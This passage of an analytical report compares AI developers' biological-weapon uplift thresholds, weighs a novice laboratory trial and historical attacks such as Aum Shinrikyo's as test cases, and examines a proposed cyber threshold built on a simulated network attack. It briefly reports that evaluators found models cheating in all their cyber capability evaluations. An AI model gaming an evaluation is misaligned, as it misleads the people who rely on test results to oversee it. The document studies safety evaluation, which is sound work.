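The two baseline years fall on either side of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. OpenAI's baseline therefore excludes capable chatbots, while the "online resources of 2023" could include GPT-4, so the same model should show more uplift against OpenAI's baseline.

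Three invented cases show how much the wordings differ. The verdicts below come from reading each text literally, and other readers could dispute some of them.

| Invented case | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model gets beginners past one obstacle, but nearly all fail at a later one | Probably crosses | Doubtful | Does not cross | Doubtful |
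| Beginners can make a known agent that could harm a handful of people | Crosses | Does not cross | Crosses | Does not cross |
| Beginners can make a mass-casualty weapon, but a free model from 2024 already made that possible | Crosses | Unclear | Crosses | Unclear |

The first case depends largely on whether the threshold uses "or" or "and". The 2025 list gives Anthropic's threshold as obtaining, producing "or" deploying a weapon, so help with one stage could be enough. The 2026 wording requires help to make or obtain the weapon "and" deploy it. In the second case, the companies disagree about how much harm the weapon must be able to cause. The third case depends entirely on the baseline.

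None of the four wordings gives a number for "significant" or "meaningful". The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must use their own judgement, and that this makes companies hard to compare. It also warns that information alone may not get a beginner past practical obstacles, such as lack of access to a laboratory. It therefore recommends using the lower threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards.

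### Three precautions and one clearance

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters for dangerous requests and answers, and stronger security against theft of the model. It used these safeguards because, after trials with human participants, probing by experts and several automated tests, it could not rule out the uplift described in its lower threshold, as it reported in the model's *System card*. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, kept the ordinary safeguards.

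In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser and other software for its user, and in August it released GPT-5. It treated both as High for biology, though it had no definitive evidence that either could help a novice in the way the threshold describes. Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3 Pro, released in November, to be below its own lower threshold.

The companies used different tests and worded their thresholds differently. They may also have required different levels of evidence, and a developer that flags models as a precaution will flag some that a developer waiting for proof of danger would clear. These four verdicts therefore don't show that Gemini 3 Pro was the least dangerous of the models.

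### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on whether the 2025 designations were false alarms comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026). The study randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups and had them attempt a series of laboratory tasks. One group had the internet but no AI models, and the other had mid-2025 AI models. The tasks were a safe stand-in for part of the work of making a biological weapon.

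Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of the individual tasks in a statistical model and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI may therefore have helped a good deal or slightly hindered.

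The main result is uncertain because there were only nine completions in total. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two completion rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. If AI had truly doubled the completion rate, to about 13%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of producing a statistically significant difference. Researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to raise that chance to 80%.

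The two results may also be compatible. Suppose AI multiplied the success rate by 1.4 on each of three successive tasks, and success at one task did not affect the next. The chance of completing all three would then be multiplied by about 2.7 (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4). Real tasks are not independent, but the example shows how modest gains at each step could compound into a large overall gain, which the completion figures do not quite rule out.

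The trial is evidence against the most alarming possibility, that mid-2025 models made typical beginners five times as likely to succeed.

How well the trial tests the 2025 designations also depends on how closely its conditions match the thresholds. The participants are a good match, since all three companies' lower thresholds concern people with little expertise or few resources. The models used in the trial are more comparable to Claude Opus 4 than to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, near the end of the June-to-August trial. They are too old to provide much evidence about the models of 2026.

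The control group used the internet of 2025, not the tools of 2021 or 2023 that the two dated baselines specify. The 2025 internet was probably at least as helpful as those older tools, so the AI group's advantage might have been somewhat larger against either baseline. The participants also had a few months at most, whereas Anthropic's 2025 wording allows an attacker up to a year.

The average result for 153 people is weak evidence about rare users who gain far more than the rest. The AI group had 77 people, so a type of user would have to make up about 4% of the recruitment pool for the group to have a 95% chance of including at least one. A real attacker would not be a random recruit either. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attempted biological attacks in the 1990s, included trained scientists.

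### Were the designations false alarms?

The answer depends on who carries the burden of proof, so the same definition and evidence can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose a company defined "meaningful" help as doubling a beginner's chance of success on a typical task, and its only evidence was the trial's range of 0.74 to 2.62. If the company clears a model only when the whole range is below 2, it would judge this model to be over the threshold. It would clear the same model if its rule were to count a model as over the threshold only when the whole range is above 2.

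In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI said they could not rule out that their models could give typical beginners a large advantage. Neither company claimed that the models could do so. If they had, their designations would look more like false alarms than not. Months later, a randomised trial could not rule out a doubling, so the precaution was reasonable by the standard the companies used. Nobody had the trial's results in 2025, so they can't count against the quality of the decisions themselves. They belong in the answer key, which may use later evidence.

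The trial would have been far more informative if the threshold had been stated as a number. If a company had set its threshold at a fivefold increase in a typical beginner's chance of success, the trial could have shown that its designation was probably too cautious. The trial doesn't settle that question for a twofold threshold, and it can't settle it for a threshold of "meaningful" help until someone defines the word.

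In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to replace such words with a common number. Their method estimates the expected harm from each type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm done by a success, then compares the total with and without AI. For biology, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number. The novice trial bears only on the chance of success, and only for part of an attack by one type of attacker.

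### When safeguards become the default

By 2026 Anthropic had largely stopped relying on a judgement of whether a model had crossed the lower threshold, which it now calls CB-1. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, the company applies the CB-1 protections by default to new models at the public frontier. It says it may analyse this question in less detail once it has the necessary safeguards in place, because the answer then matters less to its overall assessment of risk.

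Anthropic's tests for CB-1 would be unlikely to give a clear answer anyway. Human experts averaged 22% on a virology question set, while Opus 4.8 scored 47%, Opus 4.7 scored 50% and Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model with restricted access, scored 57%. All three model scores are far above the level that Anthropic treats as notable. Yet in the novice trial, access to models that already did well on biology questions did not clearly improve laboratory performance.

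Another automated test, which measures whether a model can evade DNA-synthesis companies' screening of orders, ranked the models incorrectly. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none, although Mythos Preview is the more capable model. Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview chose a reasonable approach and that the automated grader wrongly penalised it. The company does not use this test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. An outsider who ran a retrospective test using only the published scores would have recorded a false difference between the two models.

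Applying safeguards by default makes sense if missing a dangerous model would be far worse than a false alarm. It also avoids the work of reaching a verdict that would change nothing. But the threshold then no longer separates a developer's dangerous leading models from its harmless ones, and nobody will learn how many of the designations were false alarms.

For a while the threshold separated the leading models from the cheaper ones, as it did for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, but that gap has since narrowed. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities. In September it released Claude Sonnet 5.5, a faster and cheaper model than its main one. Anthropic (2026) reports on its transparency page that Sonnet 5.5 also has CB-1 capabilities and gets the same protections as Opus 5. Whether a model has really crossed CB-1 would matter again if a developer wanted to remove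 the safeguards, or to publish the model's weights so that anyone could remove them.

### Anthropic rewords its higher threshold

The lower threshold now makes little difference for Anthropic's leading models, so the higher one, CB-2, matters more. Anthropic has changed the wording of CB-2 at least twice since early 2025. The first column below comes from the Forum's list, and the other two come from the Opus 4.8 system card, which shows the old and new texts side by side.

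| | 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Version 3.3, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| How much help | Substantial uplift, for instance by designing new weapons or greatly speeding up existing work | "Significantly help" | Substitute for a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds |
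| Harm | Not stated | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Baseline | Not stated | Not stated | The best AI models of 2023 |

Read literally, version 3.1 could cover a great many models. A model that saves an expert team months of reading and planning has arguably helped it significantly, and if the team's project is dangerous enough, the model would meet the threshold. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 may save even experts substantial time in these fields. It is hard to see how a reader outside the company could have used "significantly help" to distinguish that model from one that crosses the threshold.

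Version 3.3 is easier to apply because it describes a specific substitution. A model meets the threshold if it can do the job, from design to deployment, of one of the few specialists a team would normally have to recruit. Greatly speeding up existing work, which was one of the threshold's examples in 2025, no longer counts unless it amounts to replacing the specialist.

Anthropic is unsure how much Opus 4.8 might accelerate weapons development by people who already have the expertise. That uncertainty could have justified a precautionary designation under the 2025 wording, but it no longer bears directly on the threshold under version 3.3. In an invented case, a model halves the time an expert team needs, but the team still has to recruit one scarce specialist. This case would probably cross the 2025 threshold but does not cross the present one.

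The revision also widens the threshold in one respect, since a weapon now needs to be only as harmful as COVID-19, whereas before it had to be far worse. The new version is therefore not simply stricter or more lenient than the previous one.

Anthropic (2026) says in its public log of policy updates that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold to better track the threat of concern. In the Opus 4.8 system card, published two days after the revision took effect, the company instead calls the change a clarification of what it had always meant. It adds that its earlier arguments for why a model did not cross the old threshold would also work for the new one.

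That statement is close to a retrospective test. Anthropic applied the new wording to its past cases and reported that no verdict would change, but it did not publish the comparison case by case. A larger problem is that the verdicts it mentions all concern models it had judged to be below the threshold. The check could show that these models would stay below the threshold under the new wording. But it included no dangerous models, so it could not show whether the new wording would catch one, and a threshold worded so narrowly that no model could ever cross it would also pass.

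A fuller test would add constructed cases that should cross the threshold. It would also have outside judges decide whether faster work by experts should count, because the revision changed the answer to that question most.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy keeps the biological text of version 3.3 unchanged. Anthropic judged Opus 5 to be below the CB-2 threshold.

### What the higher verdicts rest on

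Several recent CB-2 verdicts depend on a verdict about an earlier model. Anthropic cleared Mythos Preview because the model was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and sorting good hypotheses from bad ones. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the Opus 4.7 system card, says Anthropic then cleared Opus 4.7 because it was weaker than Mythos Preview, which the company had been comfortable with on biology. Anthropic used the same reasoning for Opus 4.8, and so ran only automated tests, with no expert probing or trials with human participants.

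The reasoning is sound if the comparison and the original verdict are both right. But if the verdict on Mythos Preview was wrong, the weaker models would have passed on the basis of a bad argument, and the three verdicts would provide only one independent piece of evidence.

The automated tests cannot replace the original verdict. In one, built with Dyno Therapeutics, a model analyses unpublished biological data, predicts how other sequences will perform and proposes new ones. Dyno had already given the exercise to 57 people from the top of the US job market in this field. Opus 4.8 beat the 90th percentile of those people at prediction but did not reach the 75th percentile at design. Anthropic calls the skill necessary but insufficient for the danger that concerns it, so a low score is evidence that a model is under the threshold, but a high score does not establish that it is over.

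An outside review of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, points to the same dependence on human judgement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* finds that Anthropic's conclusion rests mostly on exercises in which experts and non-experts worked with the model and found its strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance lacking. MCNAIR adds that, to its knowledge, Anthropic had introduced no new automated CB-2 test since the Opus 4.8 card in May. Exercises with people are probably closer to the real threat than any question set, but they are slow, expensive and hard for outsiders to repeat, so other raters cannot easily check whether they would reach the same verdict.

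### Compared with what?

Every verdict on uplift needs a baseline, and developers disagree about whether it should stay fixed. OpenAI's threshold uses the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's higher threshold uses the AI models of 2023. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Amazon and Meta instead compare a model with the research and tools that are publicly available at the time. The additional risk over whatever people already have is called marginal risk. Alaga and Chen (2025) made the choice of baseline the title question of their paper on the subject, *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*

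The main argument for a fixed baseline year is that it exposes risk creep, the build-up of small increases from one release to the next. Suppose the threshold is a doubling of a beginner's chance of success, and each new model raises that chance by 30% over the model before it. If the baseline moves at every release, no model ever crosses the threshold, because each is compared only with the one before it. If the baseline is fixed, the third model crosses, at 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 2.2 times the original chance. The tenth model reaches almost 14 times the original chance, provided that chance was low enough to rise that far.

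The argument against a fixed year is that the threshold gradually stops measuring what a release changes. If a capable model is already free to download, withholding a similar one may protect nobody, but a threshold tied to 2021 will still treat both as dangerous. Eventually almost every useful model will cross the threshold, just as almost every office computer would have exceeded the export limits of the 1990s. The Frontier Model Forum sees merit on both sides and calls the choice an open question, but warns that a fixed year may prove too inflexible in the long run.

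Part of the disagreement comes from treating two decisions as one. A fixed baseline shows how far the total danger has risen, which a government needs to know when deciding whether to strengthen its defences against epidemics. A company deciding whether to release another model needs to know how much that release would add to the danger. A moving baseline is better for this, but only if the models already available are as capable and as poorly protected as the company assumes.

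OpenAI's capability baseline is fixed, but when its advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk other developers' models already create and any public evidence about those developers' safeguards. A careless competitor can therefore affect the decision even after OpenAI has applied the threshold. OpenAI's rule that it must stay more protective than the other developer limits this effect, but the other developer's standards still influence how far OpenAI can lower its own.

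Anthropic changed its position on this in 2026. In its earlier policy, it promised to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. In the current policy, it argues that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society, and that if a careful company pauses alone, the least careful ones may set the pace of development. It now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from stronger measures that it recommends for the whole industry. The argument is persuasive when competitors are close behind. But under this approach, two companies with the same threshold can owe the public different levels of protection, depending on what each believes about the others.

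A fixed baseline gets harder to measure as time passes. Researchers can't easily give a control group the internet of 2021, and volunteers recruited today may have learned from chatbots for years, so developers increasingly have to estimate the baseline from memory and old records. Researchers could reduce the problem by running control groups now and repeating the same tasks with later models. The internet-only group in the novice trial could serve as a reference point for 2025, but a weak one, because with five completions among 76 people, its true completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%.

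## Past biological and chemical attacks as test cases

Most of the evidence about who attempts biological and chemical attacks, and why those attempts fail, comes from three cases: the Rajneeshee poisonings in Oregon in 1984, the attacks by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo between 1990 and 1995, and the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001. Laboratory trials with novices cannot provide this evidence because the volunteers don't intend to hurt anyone. None of the attackers had an AI model, so the cases cannot show whether a threshold would correctly identify a dangerous one. They can only test the assumptions behind a threshold about who attacks, how much harm they do and what prevents them from doing more.

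### Three groups of attackers

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) bases its account of the cult's weapons programmes on interviews and correspondence with former leaders. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on that work, to which he contributed in its early stages. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a physician. The cult released biological material it had produced several times in and around Tokyo in 1990 and 1993, apparently without harming anyone.

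Its chemical programme was deadlier. Nerve agent attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news account of the Danzig study. Danzig attributed the difference partly to skill. He said growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe, and the cult's lead biologist had worked on viruses.

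Lack of skill was only one obstacle. Bleek thinks the cult probably never obtained a dangerous strain and, even with one, would have struggled to grow it, protect its own members and spread the product. The cult was also badly organised for this kind of work. According to the Danzig study's summary, reprinted in Wittes (2011), *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, the leaders did the key work themselves, which preserved secrecy but kept out people with useful skills. Leaders exaggerated their progress to please the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara. When the cult tested one product on animals and saw no effect, it went ahead with the attack anyway.

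The Rajneeshees were followers of an Indian guru, with a commune in Oregon. In 1984 some of them contaminated food in local restaurants to rehearse a plan to keep opponents from voting in a county election. The attack made 751 people ill, about 45 of whom needed hospital treatment, and killed nobody. A nurse who ran the commune's medical services led the work with help from a laboratory technician, and they had ample money and the commune's own laboratory. The group did not set out to kill people, so the absence of deaths is poor evidence of what it could have done.

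The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. Peter Bergen, writing in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026), notes that the FBI eventually attributed the attack solely to Bruce Ivins, a US government biological weapons researcher with access to highly secure laboratories. Ivins died in 2008 before any trial. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had decades of training and needed little money, because his employer supplied the laboratory. Some of the letters included advice to take an antibiotic, which suggests that the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible.

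### Comparing the cases with the wording

Anthropic's current lower threshold, for people with "basic technical backgrounds", gives no figure for "catastrophic" damage, so the verdicts below use only the figures in two other documents. California's SB 53, as Anterola and colleagues summarise it, sets the minimum at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Several of the verdicts are debatable.

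| Case | Basic technical background? | Catastrophic by SB 53's figures? | Severe by OpenAI's figures? | What was missing for a deadlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshees, 1984 | Roughly: a nurse and a technician | Probably not | No | Perhaps only the intent |
| Aum, biological | No, although trained in the wrong specialism | No | No | Hands-on skill, materials and organisation, perhaps also information |
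| Aum, chemical | No: trained scientists | Probably, for the Tokyo attack | Probably not | Mainly skill in dispersal, and organisation |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | No, if the FBI was right | Not by casualties; arguable by clean-up costs | No | Unclear, perhaps the intent |

Only the Rajneeshees come close to the kind of user Anthropic's lower threshold describes, and they killed nobody. Aum resembles the well-funded expert team in Anthropic's higher threshold, but that threshold also requires far more harm than Aum caused. The wording in force since May 2026 requires at least as much harm as COVID-19, while the April wording that Anterola and colleagues quote requires far more than COVID-19.

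Suppose a model could have given Aum's virologist the bacteriology he lacked, but was too hard for an undergraduate to use. With its help, the cult might have killed several thousand people with a known agent. The model could stay below the lower threshold because it does not help beginners, and below the higher one because the harm is too small. OpenAI's two biological thresholds have a similar gap, since one concerns novices and known threats, while the other concerns experts and novel threats, or models that can complete the whole process themselves. Microsoft's thresholds cover the case better, because its Medium level, as listed by the Frontier Model Forum in May 2025, includes some assistance to a PhD-level expert developing a known threat.

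Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold describes attackers by their resources rather than their training. It covers "low to medium resourced actors", which would probably exclude Aum. Whether it covers Ivins depends on whether his employer's laboratory counts as his resource. A developer could fix these gaps in its wording without new evidence about AI.

### Why the cases cannot set the level

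No known biological or chemical attack by a group or individual outside a government, including attacks by experts, has caused harm on the scale OpenAI specifies. Bergen points out that the Islamic State produced only crude chemical weapons, even though it had some 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's. This history supports the claim that an attacker must overcome several obstacles to cause a catastrophe.

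Past attacks don't help a developer decide how much AI assistance should trigger safeguards. Three draft thresholds might trigger when a model multiplies a beginner's chance of success by two, five or fifty. All three would give the same results on the historical cases, because none of the attackers had an AI model. Testers can choose between the drafts only by using cases where their results differ. Anterola and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own risk model for biology, which they say nobody can check against "outcomes that do not exist".

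Past attacks might still help indirectly by showing how often attackers succeed without AI. Doubling a 10% chance of success is far more alarming than doubling a chance of one in 10,000. But there are too few known attempts to tell these two rates apart. Bergen describes three plots to make the poison ricin, in Britain in 2003, in Germany in 2018 and in India in 2025, none of which led to an attack. If each plot were a fair test of whether attackers succeed, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. The plots weren't fair tests, because the police intervened and nobody knows how far the plotters would have got.

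Attackers may also avoid biology because simpler methods work. The gunman who attacked the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016 had no training from a terrorist group and killed 49 people, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters did. Biological attacks are therefore rare both because they are difficult and because attackers have alternatives, and the cases do not show how much each reason contributes.

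### Novices or experts first

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a forum essay about the novice trial, uses the historical attackers to criticise thresholds based on beginners. It argues that people with some expertise will benefit from a better model before beginners do, because they know what to ask and can judge the answers. If so, a threshold based on beginners' success will trigger late. The essay proposes measuring partly trained people directly, with each person doing one task with a model and a matched task without it.

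A commenter replied with what they call a "dumb simple model". If one person in a million wants to kill millions, the United States has about 300 such people among its 300 million inhabitants, but only 0.2 among its 200,000 biology PhDs. An expert would then need to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose the same danger.

That ratio may be less extreme than it sounds. If novices succeed once in a million attempts and experts once in a hundred, experts are 10,000 times as likely to succeed. The calculation also treats attackers as a random sample of the population, whereas Aum deliberately recruited scientists. It is a good argument for keeping a threshold for novices, but there is still a case for adding one for people with partial training, since even a rare kind of attacker can be the first that a new model makes dangerous.

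### The dispute over hands-on skill

"Tacit knowledge" is skill that people learn through practice and struggle to put into words. Nearly every biological threshold depends on how much it matters. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, a model that only answers questions offers a beginner little help, and high scores on written tests will cause false alarms. Those scores are a much better warning if written instructions can replace most of that knowledge.

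In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that developers overrate this obstacle and that safety assessments wrongly assume a motivated user needs tacit knowledge to build a biological weapon. They examine a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, along with past efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses. From these cases they derive "elements of success" for technical projects, which they believe a language model can describe. They then questioned three models from 2024 about a difficult virology task and report that all three gave accurate guidance. They conclude that existing models can guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

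The Norwegian case is weaker evidence than it first appears. It concerns chemistry, where Danzig also thought a trained person could follow a recipe. Aum ran both chemical and biological programmes, and only the chemical one succeeded. The Norwegian, Anders Behring Breivik, had also advocated biological weapons in his manifesto, but Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he obtained any, and he may never have tried. One successful bomb-maker also doesn't show how often people with the same instructions fail.

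A separate objection to the dialogues with the models is that accurate instructions help only if the user can carry them out and recognise mistakes. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who collected oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, argues in *Bio hazards*, a magazine article, that a user who needs a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. A researcher from the novice trial says in the same article that the models often gave plausible but wrong answers. A beginner might spend weeks following wrong answers that a specialist questioning the model could discard.

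Brent and McKelvey could reasonably respond that models are improving and people can acquire skill. A model that looks at photographs of an experiment and corrects errors as they happen could teach some of what a supervisor teaches. Harvard's Belfer Center expects language models and open-source biological tools to help users "substitute for previously tacit knowledge". Anterola and colleagues write that none of the recent work, including Brent and McKelvey's, demonstrates the making of a weapon from start to finish, but that physical and practical obstacles are eroding.

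The objections seem stronger for the 2024 models that Brent and McKelvey questioned. The question remains open for later models, and Aum's history cannot settle it because the cult failed for several reasons at once. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has four stages and a group has a one-in-ten chance at each if it succeeds at the earlier ones, so its overall chance is one in 10,000. A model that made one stage certain would raise that chance tenfold, to one in 1,000, but the group would still almost certainly fail. People who stress the tenfold gain and people who stress the remaining obstacles could therefore both be right.

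Attackers can also switch to a different kind of weapon. Aum Shinrikyo turned to chemical weapons as its biological programme failed, so the obstacles to biological weapons did not protect the public from chemical ones.

### Plots that left no record

The known cases are a biased sample. The authorities did not notice Aum's biological attacks of 1990. In 1993 neighbours complained about a smell from one of the cult's buildings and police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. Investigators then concentrated on the chemical programme, and Bleek says that apparently nobody had questioned key members in detail about the biological one before the Danzig study. If the cult had never attacked the subway, its biological programme might still be unknown. In Oregon, health officials at first suspected infected food handlers, and the deliberate poisoning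 was discovered about a year later, after the guru accused his own former aides.

Successful attacks are more likely to become known than failed ones, so the record makes attacks look easier, and would-be attackers rarer, than they are. For AI thresholds, it may matter more that people who give up while reading because the material is too difficult leave almost no trace, whereas those who fail in a laboratory leave equipment, purchases and witnesses.

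Suppose 100 people give up at the reading stage for lack of usable information and ten others fail in a laboratory, and that investigators discover one of the 100 and five of the ten. They would conclude that a lack of practical skill stopped five plots out of six, although a lack of usable information stopped 100 out of 110. A language model is most likely to help the people who are missing from the record. The table of past attacks, which rarely shows a lack of information as the obstacle, could therefore make models look safer than they are. Nobody knows how many such people there are, so this is a reason to read the table cautiously, but it isn't evidence of a hidden danger.

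Expert opinion does not easily fill the gap. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after Aum and the anthrax letters, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty terrorist attack with such weapons within five or ten years. No such attack followed. Anyone recruiting independent judges for a threshold test should check how accurate the judges' earlier forecasts were.

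### Would AI have changed a past plot?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says that Aum operated with "limited expertise" and that similar groups with AI could achieve far more devastating results. It offers no experiment to support this, and "limited expertise" fits poorly with the scientific training of Aum's leaders. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have re-run a historical plot with and without an AI model, although one may exist in classified or private work.

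Bergen describes two studies that are more relevant to current attackers. The non-profit Tech Against Terrorism questioned 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen supplied information beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave "real assistance" with making such a weapon or planning an attack. The study examined the models' answers, not whether an attacker could use them. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram and found that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. None of this involved weapons of mass destruction, but it shows that at least one violent group has used AI for more than propaganda.

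Researchers could test Aum's case more directly by identifying the decisions where the cult went wrong and giving safe equivalents to people with similar training who had never studied the case. Half would use an AI model, and judges would count the errors each group noticed. The questions would need tight security because together they would amount to a list of corrections to a failed weapons programme.

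Even then the result would be hard to interpret. Today's models have probably been trained on published accounts of why Aum failed, so they might identify the cult's mistakes by repeating those accounts rather than by understanding the biology. That would break the rule that a retrospective test may use only information available at the time. The experiment would also leave out the cult's hierarchy. Aum already had animal tests showing that one of its products did not work, and a correct answer from a model might have made no more difference to Asahara than those tests did.

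## A proposed cyber threshold applied to models already evaluated

A cyberattack, unlike a biological attack, can be tested safely from start to finish, because a model can break into a simulated network without harming anyone. In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues used one such simulation to propose a threshold that all developers could share. They call it a floor, meaning a minimum that companies may exceed with stricter rules. A model that completes the simulated attack within a fixed budget reaches the floor and must get stronger safeguards.

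### How the floor works

The simulation is called "The Last Ones". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built it to resemble a small company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network. Nobody defends the network, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm.

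Each attempt has a budget of 100 million tokens. Before testing, evaluators must also fix the number of attempts and the software through which the model acts. They then calculate a confidence interval for the model's true completion rate, and the model reaches the floor if the lower end of that interval is above zero.

Anterola and colleagues chose zero because no model from before 2026 had completed the attack, and because any other rate, such as 5%, would need its own justification. They intend the floor to be the lowest of several thresholds, with higher ones for finding new vulnerabilities and breaking into well-defended targets. As with other capability thresholds, reaching the floor does not by itself bar a model's release.

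### The results for six models

The second column below gives the results that Anterola and colleagues list. The third comes from AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview and AISI's later post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The last column gives the range of true completion rates compatible with AISI's figures, using 95% confidence intervals of the kind the floor requires.

| Model | Completions listed | AISI's runs at 100 million tokens | Compatible true rates |
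|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 of 10 | None | Unknown at this budget |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 0–52% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0–52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 | 7–65%, then 26–88% |

The zeros in the second column are weaker evidence than they look, because many of the runs got less than the floor's token budget. AISI stopped ten of its fifteen Opus 4.5 runs and five of its ten GPT-5.3 Codex runs at 10 million tokens, and it never gave GPT-4o more than that. Of the four models with no completions, only Opus 4.6 had ten attempts at the floor's full budget. GPT-5.4, which is not on the list, also had ten such attempts and no completions.

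GPT-5.5 reaches the floor on either reported figure. Anterola and colleagues give 2 in 10, which they take from OpenAI's system card, while AISI reports 3 in 10.

Both figures for Mythos Preview come from AISI. The first, from April, is for an early version of the model, and the second is for a checkpoint saved later in its development. If the two versions had the same true completion rate, ten runs of each would still produce a gap this large about 37% of the time. The same calculation applies to the gap between GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview on AISI's figures. AISI has other evidence that the newer checkpoint was better: it solved a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version had never solved it. A developer could therefore test a version that scores below the floor and release a later one that scores above it, so the rule needs to specify which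 version evaluators test and when they must test again.

### One completion is enough

The confidence interval is of a type called Clopper–Pearson. Its lower end is the smallest true rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would still occur 2.5% of the time. For a single success in n runs, the lower end L satisfies

1 − (1 − L)^n = 0.025.

With one success in ten runs, L is 0.25%, and it stays above zero however many runs the evaluators do. L is exactly zero when there are no successes, so the statistical condition is the same as requiring at least one completion. Anterola and colleagues added the condition so that the verdict would not depend on "a single noisy draw", but it makes no difference to any verdict.

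A model with a true completion rate of 20% has a 0.8^10, or about 11%, chance of failing all ten attempts. If two laboratories each ran ten attempts on it, they would reach opposite verdicts 19% of the time. By the same kind of interval, a result of 0 in 10 is compatible with true rates of up to 31%.

A rule that triggers on one completion is still defensible. A model can't get through 32 steps of an attack by guessing, so one genuine completion proves that it has the ability. And an attacker who can pay for a hundred attempts may need only one to succeed.

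A recorded completion may not be genuine. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that completes the attack once by exploiting a mistake in the simulation reaches the floor without having shown the ability. The best protection is for someone to read the full record of each completion, and the proposal would be stronger if it required that.

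Requiring two completions would also help. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) count a model as able to do a task only if it succeeds in at least two independent runs, to rule out lucky successes. The table shows how often a model would reach the floor under three versions of the rule.

| True completion rate | At least 1 success in 10 runs | At least 2 in 10 | At least 2 in 30 |
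|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 5% | 40% | 9% | 45% |
| 10% | 65% | 26% | 82% |
| 20% | 89% | 62% | 99% |

Requiring two successes in ten runs nearly eliminates triggers from very weak models, but it misses a model with a 20% completion rate more than a third of the time. Increasing the number of runs to thirty largely fixes this but triples the maximum token use per model, from one billion to three billion.

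The rule could instead require the lower end of the interval to exceed a positive rate such as 5%. A model would then need three completions in ten runs. GPT-5.5 would cross the threshold on AISI's count but not on OpenAI's, so whether it needed safeguards would depend on a small difference between the two counts.

### How the budget changes the verdict

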